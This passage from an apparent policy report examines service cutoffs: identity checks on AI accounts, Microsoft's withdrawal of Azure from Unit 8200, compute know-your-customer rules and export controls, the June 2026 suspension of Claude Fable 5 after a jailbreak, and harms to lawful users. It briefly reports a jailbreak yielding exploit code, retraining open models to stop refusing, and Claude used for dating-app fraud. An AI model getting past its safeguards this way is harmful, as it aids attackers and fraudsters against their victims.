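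Anthropic already asks some existing customers to prove their identity. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, the owner may have to pass a check to keep it. This is less intrusive than checking everybody, and it gives a wrongly suspected customer a way to avoid a ban.

Identity checks could hurt resellers more than bans do, because they make each replacement account more expensive. A network of 20,000 accounts might need 20,000 real or convincing identities. Restricted models provide some encouraging evidence. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the general public. But restricted models have far fewer users and are harder for a reseller to offer, so this does not show how well identity checks would work for a model with millions of customers.

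Resellers have already exploited programmes meant to have some control over who joined. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Criminals also trick real people into completing identity checks and then take over the verified session. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model through a supplier. It stole keys but did not get the model.

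The researchers in the chikungunya case were apparently real scientists with a real project. An identity check, if it worked, would have revealed their link to the military institute at the start, and Anthropic could have asked for details of the laboratory, the funding and the safety review. Anthropic would still have had to make the hardest decision, which was whether to trust the answers.

These programmes can also exclude good scientists. A university department can vouch for its staff, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory may have nobody the developer recognises to vouch for them. A scientist Anthropic turned away could try another developer or use an open-weight model that requires no application.

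## Cloud compute: customer checks, and Microsoft's withdrawal of service from an Israeli military unit

A scientist who turns to an open-weight model after a developer refuses them an account still needs a machine to run it on. The largest of these models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many people rent from a cloud company. That company could refuse them too, but it would first have to learn what they are doing. Microsoft ran into this difficulty in September 2025, when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. The case was mainly about stored phone calls, but a company that rents out AI chips faces the same difficulty, because it has usually promised not to look at its customers' files.

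### Eight thousand terabytes of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit collected mobile calls from across Gaza and the West Bank, which its officers could play back and analyse. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian article, traces the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. Sources said the unit held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a data centre in the Netherlands. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the investigation also found that the military checked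 this intelligence against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

No law obliged Microsoft to respond. Its terms of service ban using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations with help from technical consultants. Employees and investors were already pressing the company over its work for the Israeli military. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

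On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers read only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's account, showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services.

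Storage records can show that a customer keeps thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre, but not whether the files are phone calls or satellite pictures. Sources inside Unit 8200 told the Guardian what the files were, and Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments therefore kept Microsoft from checking whether a customer was obeying its rule against mass surveillance.

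Better identity checks would not have helped, because Microsoft had a good idea who its customer was. Its internal data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to reporting that Daily Sabah summarises. But the company could have asked more questions at the start. If The Guardian is right that Microsoft and the unit planned the move to Azure together, someone at Microsoft could have asked what the intelligence material was before any of it arrived.

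### What the unit lost

Microsoft ended particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its other work for Israel, such as protecting the country's computer networks. The withdrawal was therefore much narrower than closing a merchant account.

Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions, so the recordings' destination is unconfirmed.

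Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires an average speed of about 106 gigabits a second, roughly a hundred times that of a very fast home connection. An intelligence agency moving data between large data centres could arrange this without difficulty, though a small company would struggle. Storing the data would cost $160,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, which is not expensive by military standards.

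Closing an account can tip off a CSAM seller, so the card companies let the police act first. In Microsoft's case, the newspaper article tipped off the customer, and Microsoft could not have acted earlier because it didn't have the information. It could perhaps have frozen the files while it investigated, but that would have meant seizing a government's intelligence archive based on a news report.

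Nobody has published evidence on whether the surveillance shrank. The unit may have missed Azure's AI services more than the storage, though other companies sell similar services. Other cloud companies also did not join Microsoft in withdrawing service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had written to Google and Amazon about their human-rights promises, and says neither company gave a substantive reply. The lack of a reply suggests that a customer leaving Microsoft could find another provider, though it does not show that Amazon took the recordings.

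Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that private companies may now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. That is true of services that run only on the company's machines, but a customer who has time to copy the data can carry on elsewhere.

### Customer checks from banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, first developed in banking, require a business to check who a customer is before and during service. A bank verifies the customer's identity, finds out who owns or controls a corporate customer, and asks what the account is for. It then watches for payments that don't fit this information and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

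*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed that the American government require similar checks from companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The companies would verify customers whose use passed a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the checks covered frontier development but did not affect most customers.

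Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls on chips. A company can't easily get back a chip it has shipped, whereas a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer rents and stop the service at any time. This argument is strong when the customer needs thousands of chips for months.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper by Heim and colleagues, assigns cloud companies four roles. Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 show that a company can perform some of these roles but not others.

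| Role | What the cloud company does | The Unit 8200 case |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data on its machines from theft | Not at issue |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on who its customers are and what they use | Microsoft had records of subscriptions, storage and AI services |
| Verifier | Checks what customers say about their work | Journalists supplied the evidence that Microsoft could not get |
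| Enforcer | Limits or ends service to customers who break the rules | Microsoft disabled some services seven weeks after the first article |

OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, could see the requests users sent. A company that only rents out machines usually has to look for misuse in its billing records.

### What the bill reveals

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. From these it can estimate the amount of computation:

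operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a large model. At the H100's useful speed, that takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an assumed price close to what smaller suppliers charged for an H100 in 2025, the training would cost about $174 million.

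A cloud company would easily notice such a customer. Training also tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data, whereas the load on a model that answers users rises and falls with demand. The customer can encrypt the training data, but the cloud company still knows how many chips it is billing for. If the customer split the work between ten suppliers, each would still receive an order for 2,900 chips, and the training would be slower and more complicated.

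Somebody who only wants to run an existing model needs far less. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory on its chips, enough to hold the model and leave some room for the conversation it is processing.

| | Training with 10^26 operations | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 29,000 | 8 |
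| Time | 100 days | As long as the user wants |
| Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | About $174 million | $480 a day |
| Operations per day | 10^24 | At most about 2.8 × 10^20 |

At that rate, the eight-chip server would need about 990 years to reach 10^26 operations. Even at double the price, the server would cost less than $1,000 a day.

Someone can do a lot of harm with one server in that time. The invented people that Claude played on the Chinese company's dating apps sent about 169,000 messages a day. Suppose an eight-chip server produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second across all its conversations. That comes to about 173 million tokens a day, or roughly 1,000 for each message. Reading the earlier messages would use some of the capacity, but a romance fraud on that scale would still need only one or a few servers.

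Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch one day's use of an eight-chip server would also catch university laboratories, small software companies and hobbyists, whose bills look the same. The cloud company would then have to find out what each customer was doing, which Microsoft could not do with Unit 8200.

### A university rents what it cannot buy

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American export controls barred from sale to China. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, and Reuters found the purchase in public tender documents. At least ten other Chinese organisations had looked for restricted American technology or cloud services in similar ways.

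Amazon said it complied with American law, and it probably did. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese university that could not buy an H100 could therefore generally rent one located in another country.

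The purchase was also far too small to train a frontier model, though it was enough for a research project. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 11,200 chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^22 operations on H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 6,200 times larger. Amazon's prices were higher in 2024, so the university probably got even less.

A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. This would have identified Shenzhen University, because the intermediary could not simply have put its own name on the account, but it would not necessarily have stopped the university. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but the university's purchase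 was far too small for that requirement to apply. The department would have gained the power to restrict particular customers or countries, so it could have acted on what it learned.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. The identity checks came from a separate order issued in Trump's first term, but Microsoft was still asking for compulsory checks in December 2026.

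In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. One of the sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the legal clarity to "do the right thing". Banks, by contrast, are required to report suspicious payments.

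### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted before Congress had finished, with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

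The rule controls the chips, which avoids the question of whether cloud service is an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, much as a bank would.

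A data centre already supplying such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports. This threat resembles a card network's power over an acquirer. The American government may have no direct authority over a data centre in Singapore, but it can block the export of the additional American chips that the data centre needs.

The size threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit operations:

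989 × 16 = 15,824

The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s. That is far stricter than 10^26 operations, because 758 chips would need more than ten years to do that much training. Splitting an order between sites may not keep a customer below the threshold either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the rule adds up the compute at data centres that are networked to work as one.

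But an eight-chip server has only about 1% of the threshold amount. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have paid for less than 15 hours on a cluster at the threshold. A purchase that small would probably fall outside the rule, unless the same data centre was already supplying a lot of compute to other Chinese customers. The rule also applies mainly to data centres abroad. An American company that rents out chips at home has not exported them. According to Wiley's analysis, the bureau has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud services.

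The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. This exception brings back the problem of visibility, because the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model. A data centre operator that relies on the exception has to trust what the customer says or find some way to check the work, and a large social media company could have good reasons to do both.

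The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If it did, the earlier position on cloud services is important. Morrison Foerster calls the claims in the new rule about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

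The rule is too new for anyone to know how much it will reduce Chinese companies' access to compute. It is also a national-security measure aimed at customers from particular countries, so it doesn't limit how many chips a fraudster in London or a maker of deepfakes in Ohio can rent.

### Microsoft asks for compulsory checks

Smith (2023) told a Senate committee that AI developers should have to know their customers, the cloud their models run on, and the content those models produce. He returned to the idea on 8 December 2026. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to make American cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *微软主张加强AI监管 建议赋予政府暂停危险模型发布的权力* (2026) describes a slightly different duty, under which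 cloud companies would check customers, as banks do, when serving the most advanced models.

Checking customers who build models would catch large training runs, while checking those who use an advanced model would catch more of the people who want help with a cyberattack. Checks on users would do this only if the cloud company supplies the model or knows that it is on the rented machine.

Smith presented the checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, according to The News International. But a size threshold is least useful for these models, because people who misuse them seldom need to train one from scratch. To offer much protection, the checks would have to cover someone renting a single server.

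Smith's argument for making checks compulsory is more convincing. He thinks AI companies can't regulate themselves effectively while they compete for customers (ABC News, *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'*, 2026). A cloud company that demanded a passport and a description of the work might lose customers to one that asked only for a card number. Requiring both companies to make the same checks would remove the second one's advantage, much as Visa's fines gave reluctant acquirers a reason to act.

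Microsoft would also benefit, because it already has the staff and systems to check business customers, and a new duty would cost it less per customer than it would cost a small competitor. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, particularly any exemption for small suppliers, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Such an exemption would protect competition, but abusers could avoid the checks by using exempt suppliers.

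### Open-weight models as substitutes

The effect of a cloud company's refusal depends on what the customer could run elsewhere. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. That December, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

If the gap is still eight months at most, someone who downloads a leading open-weight model in December 2026 gets something comparable to the best closed models of April. These estimates rely heavily on benchmarks, and a model can do well on a familiar test without being as good at long, messy tasks. But a model somewhat worse than the benchmarks suggest can still write fraud messages or propaganda competently.

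The delay is more valuable in hacking and biology, where the newest models may be able to do things that older ones cannot. A software company can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an equally capable open-weight model. Developers can also restrict dangerous biological requests on a closed model while they work out better safeguards. These benefits are temporary. Once an open-weight model catches up, users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, using a tiny fraction of the compute that went into its original training.

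Restricting the release of open-weight models would significantly harm lawful users. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wants Congress to keep the models available and points to lower AI costs across many industries. Cloud companies also have an interest in open-weight models, which The News International notes bring them business from beyond the few big AI developers. Every company that runs its own copy has to rent or buy machines.

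Customers can rent those machines from many suppliers. Besides Amazon, Google and Microsoft, there are specialists in AI chips such as CoreWeave, smaller companies that let customers start with an email address and a payment card, and Salad's network of home computers. China also has large cloud companies of its own. No private body can fine all these suppliers as Visa fines banks, though the American government has some power over those that need American chips.

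Changing compute supplier is also easier than changing bank, because a user with a copy of an open-weight model can load it on a new server within hours. Suppose a cloud company closes an abuser's account every ten days. If getting a replacement takes one hour, the abuser has access more than 99% of the time. If an identity check makes it take two days, access falls to 80%. Even this modest reduction depends on somebody noticing the abuse every ten days, and a company that can see only the bill is unlikely to notice it.

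### What checks could still achieve

Checks would work best on large training projects, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of connected chips, a customer cannot hide an order of that size, and losing the chips halfway through would seriously set back the project. Governments would also learn who was training very large models, including companies they had not heard of. But many frontier developers own their data centres or have long contracts with one supplier, so governments would learn little about them from checks on ordinary rentals.

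Records on small customers would be more useful for investigating misuse than for preventing it. If police find a server used for fraud or a break-in, a verified name or a traceable payment may lead them to the person who rented it. Payment records have a similar use in cases of livestreamed child abuse. Some people would also be less willing to misuse a server rented in their own name.

Banks' experience suggests that customer checks by cloud companies would have only a modest effect. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the world's financial system, despite years of compulsory customer checks. Cloud companies would have less information than banks, which can see the payments they are supposed to judge. Criminals could also open accounts with stolen or borrowed identities, as resellers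 of model access already do.

The checks would also add the most, relative to the bill, for the customers least likely to cause concern. If verifying a customer cost $20, an invented figure, it would add about 4% to one day's rent of an eight-chip server. A student renting one chip for two hours would pay $5 in rent, and the check would cost four times that. Cloud companies could absorb the expense for customers who stay, but many small customers try a service once and leave.

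Privacy is a stronger objection. An identity check gives the cloud company passport details that thieves might steal. A duty to report suspicious work intrudes further, because a company that fears a penalty will want to know more about what its customers are doing. Hospitals, law firms and journalists rent cloud servers partly because the supplier has promised not to read their files. If Microsoft had routinely searched its customers' storage, it might have found the Palestinian phone calls without The Guardian's help, but it would also have searched every other customer's files.

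One compromise would be to verify identity for everyone who rents powerful chips, collect usage figures only above a size threshold, and require a court order before anyone looks at the files. This would leave most misuse of open-weight models undetected until a victim, a journalist or the police found it by other means, but investigators would then have the identity of whoever rented the chips.

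Customer checks and service withdrawals would lead some lawful customers to leave American cloud suppliers. A European company may not want its supplier to report its work to the American government, and Microsoft's withdrawal of service from an Israeli military unit gave other governments a reason to ask which of their own services an American company could switch off. If enough lawful customers moved to suppliers outside American control, the United States would lose sight of part of the market it wanted to monitor. This is less of a risk for the largest training runs, because most suppliers of that much compute still depend on American chips, but a customer who needs only a single server has many other suppliers to choose from.

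## Cutoffs that hit lawful users: the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lawful customers can also lose an American service because the government orders the supplier to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

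### An export control on a model

The two products share one model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but its classifiers blocked most requests related to hacking, along with many harmless ones.

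*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The department had long held that renting out cloud compute was not an export, but it now required a licence for access to a model. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens in California.

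According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

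Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It then tried the tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, anyone who wanted this kind of help could have got it from another model while Fable 5 was offline.

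Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted the product back on sale. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He found no risks beyond those that other public models also pose.

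Officials still had reason to be cautious, because someone had got past the safeguards of a model only days old and they could not be sure what else the technique would unlock. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. A short pause for testing might have been reasonable, but it is harder to see why the order covered only foreign nationals, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

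### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address may show which country a customer is in, but a French engineer in Texas can have the same bank, employer and office network as an American colleague.

API customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, points out that people can reach a model indirectly, through their employer's software, a coding tool or an automated agent. Even checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough, because companies with accounts would also have had to check their own staff and customers.

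A supplier can limit a cutoff to its intended targets only if it already has the information needed to identify them. Anthropic can single out an account, a model or a type of request because its systems handle all three. To single out foreigners, it would have had to ask an enormous number of people for proof of citizenship.

The government's first concession mostly avoided this problem. Tech Policy Press reports that on 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign staff use the model. A list is much easier to apply than a rule about nationality, but this one did not restore the public's access to Fable 5.

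Anthropic eventually adopted an even narrower fix, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, notifies the user, and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, so it still affects lawful users. But losing the better model's help with one request harms them much less than losing access to the model altogether.

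### The objections and the terms

On 14 June, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) summarises their arguments. The signatories agreed that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said other models had equivalent abilities and that any secure coding assistant has to recognise insecure code. They considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. The number of signatories later passed 100, according to SC Media.

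If attackers could have switched to equivalent models, defenders could have too. The signatories' case is stronger for Mythos 5, because only approved defenders had it. Suspending it took a tool away from them but not from attackers, unless somebody had stolen access.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the suspension frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. They could move to Opus 4.8, though Greenberg Traurig warned them to check first whether their contracts and data rules allowed it. Nobody has published an estimate of what the interruption cost them.

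The controls ended on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for and fix security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised officials earlier access to some new models and significant computing power for testing and research. Anthropic describes these promises as collaboration, and some continued earlier work, but it made them under pressure from a licence requirement on its best products. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

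OpenAI restricted the release of its new Sol model on 26 June at President Trump's request. An executive order earlier that month had set up a scheme for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the suspension of its competitor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Railway: nine minutes and eight hours

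A supplier's mistake can do hours of damage even if the supplier corrects it within minutes. Railway runs other companies' software, partly on Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026 Google suspended Railway's account without warning, as part of an automated action against many accounts. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) describe what happened from Railway's side in *Incident Report*.

The account was reportedly suspended at 22:20 UTC and restored at 22:29, though Railway's monitoring had detected failures at 22:10. Restoring the account did not restart the machines, and the disks and network also needed separate repairs. The outage lasted until about 06:14 the next day, making it more than 50 times as long as the nine-minute suspension.

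Railway also had machines on Amazon's cloud and in its own data centres. These kept running, but they depended on Google Cloud for the information that directs visitors to the right machine. Railway's network had a temporary copy, and when it expired, visitors could not reach these machines either.

The outage affected Railway's 3 million users, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). They could not retrieve their database backups while it lasted, and one business made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when the article appeared.

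A Railway engineer complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, according to TechRadar. But Railway's own timeline shows that the account was restored ten minutes after Railway's staff found the cause. A faster appeal would therefore have saved very little time, but a warning before the suspension might have prevented the outage.

Railway accepts responsibility for letting one supplier's action bring down its whole platform, and plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup. Cutoffs gave spam pharmacies a reason to use several suppliers at once, and mistaken cutoffs give lawful businesses the same reason. A justified cutoff is then less effective, because the business can rely on its other suppliers.

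### Losing trusted status

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access, Blue and Red, on 10 August. Nine days later, people with Blue access began reporting that they had lost it.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports passing the checks on 11 August and using the service normally until the 19th. Several others say they received no warning. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, and emailed them instructions for verifying their identity again.

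This did not work for everyone. One user who had had access for more than a month failed the new check, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the result. Another failed three times and could no longer start the process. OpenAI said on its help page at the time that Daybreak verification did not allow retries or appeals, and that support staff could not explain a result.

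The posts are anonymous and unverified, but OpenAI confirmed the main point and apologised for what it called "our error". Its explanation leaves unclear whether the fault had removed qualified people or initially approved unqualified ones. In the second case, some of the later rejections may have been correct. But without reasons, a rejected user could not tell whether there was a mistake to correct.

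OpenAI later changed the page to say that some users may get another attempt. Support staff still cannot override a decision or describe the checks behind it. A defender who relies on such a programme therefore depends on the developer's identity check.

### Lawful sex workers and game developers

Payment companies have excluded lawful customers for much longer than AI companies have. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that many large payment platforms forbid payments for sex work even where it is legal. It describes a single mother who sells intimate pictures through a payment app. The app has disabled her account several times, and she has nearly missed her rent because she could not withdraw her earnings. She is a composite based on research and real workers' experiences, so her story illustrates how the harm happens without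 establishing how common it is.

Some excluded workers take gift cards or cryptocurrency instead, but they cannot pay rent with a gift card. Switching to bank transfers can reveal a worker's legal name to a client, who may turn out to be a stalker.

Lawful games have disappeared from sale too. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to act against online shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed many sexual games and introduced a rule against content that might break payment companies' standards. Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games, including many unrelated to the campaign's complaints, from search while it reviewed them.

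Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game shops. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. Both statements can be true, and a developer whose game disappeared had nobody to appeal to, because the shop said it was following the processor, the processor cited Mastercard's rule, and Mastercard said it had made no decision about the game. Civitai's users faced a similar problem when the site tightened its rules under pressure from a processor it did not name.

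### When officials ask for a cutoff

In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop their cards from being used on Backpage, a classified-advertising site known for its sex adverts. He suggested that they might face legal consequences if they refused. Both companies withdrew within days. Backpage sued Dart, and that November the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in its favour in *Backpage v. Dart*.

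The judges held that Dart could criticise Backpage and try to persuade the card companies, but could not use his office to threaten them into suppressing lawful speech. Some of the adverts were probably for illegal services, but a cutoff would also block the lawful ones, and no court had decided which were illegal. In 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court likewise held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

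*Backpage v. Dart* did not require the card companies to return, and a company that withdraws under an unlawful threat can still choose to stay away. The ruling also offers limited help to an AI company in Anthropic's position, because Lutnick used a formal legal power and it is unclear how far courts would treat access to a model as speech. It does limit what the attorneys general who wrote to payment companies about deepfake tools in 2025 can do, but their letter was probably lawful because it asked for action without threatening a penalty.

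Federal policy has since moved towards protecting lawful businesses' access to banks. In August 2025 President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* directed bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a separate risk, and to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, named adult entertainment among the industries that the largest banks had restricted.

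The order targets refusals on political or religious grounds, so a bank can still turn away a customer because of fraud, refund claims or legal risk. It works through bank regulators, so it affects card networks only indirectly, and it does not cover cloud companies or model developers.

The order could also discourage banks from dropping sellers of deepfake tools, which the attorneys general want them to do. A program for making sexual images may have both lawful and criminal uses. A bank that closes the seller's account may have to show federal regulators that it acted because of illegal use and not because it disapproved of the business.

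### Notice, reasons and appeal

Digital-rights groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 to protect people when social media companies remove their posts or accounts. The principles call on companies to notify users and give reasons, allow appeals, and publish figures on removals. The same safeguards could apply when companies cut off payments, compute or model access.

A small error rate can affect many people when abusers are rare. In an invented example, a provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are abusers. Its software flags 90% of the abusers and 0.1% of everyone else, so the provider closes the accounts of 900 abusers and 999 lawful customers. If appeals restore 90% of the lawful customers and 5% of the abusers, about 100 lawful customers remain cut off and 45 abusers return. Whether restoring the lawful customers is worth letting those abusers back depends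 on how much harm the 45 could do.

Narrow grounds for suspension would mean fewer mistakes to appeal. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a way to score a jailbreak by how much new ability it provides, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low for new ability. A government should still make its own assessment, because these companies have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

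The main objection to giving notice is that it helps offenders. A CSAM seller can destroy evidence, Unit 8200 moved its recordings before Microsoft acted, and a thief with a stolen API key can do a lot of damage in a day. American law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicious transaction. In such cases, a supplier should be able to act first and explain later if the law allows.

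Most of the lawful users in this section posed no such urgent threat. Warning Railway, a well-known business with a Google account manager, would probably not have helped a criminal. A provider can also give reasons without revealing how its detection system works. When OpenAI removes Daybreak access because of a user's security settings, it tells the user which requirement they no longer meet. It could do something similar for at least some failed identity checks.

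The safeguards that suppliers now offer vary:

| | Card payments | Cloud services | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
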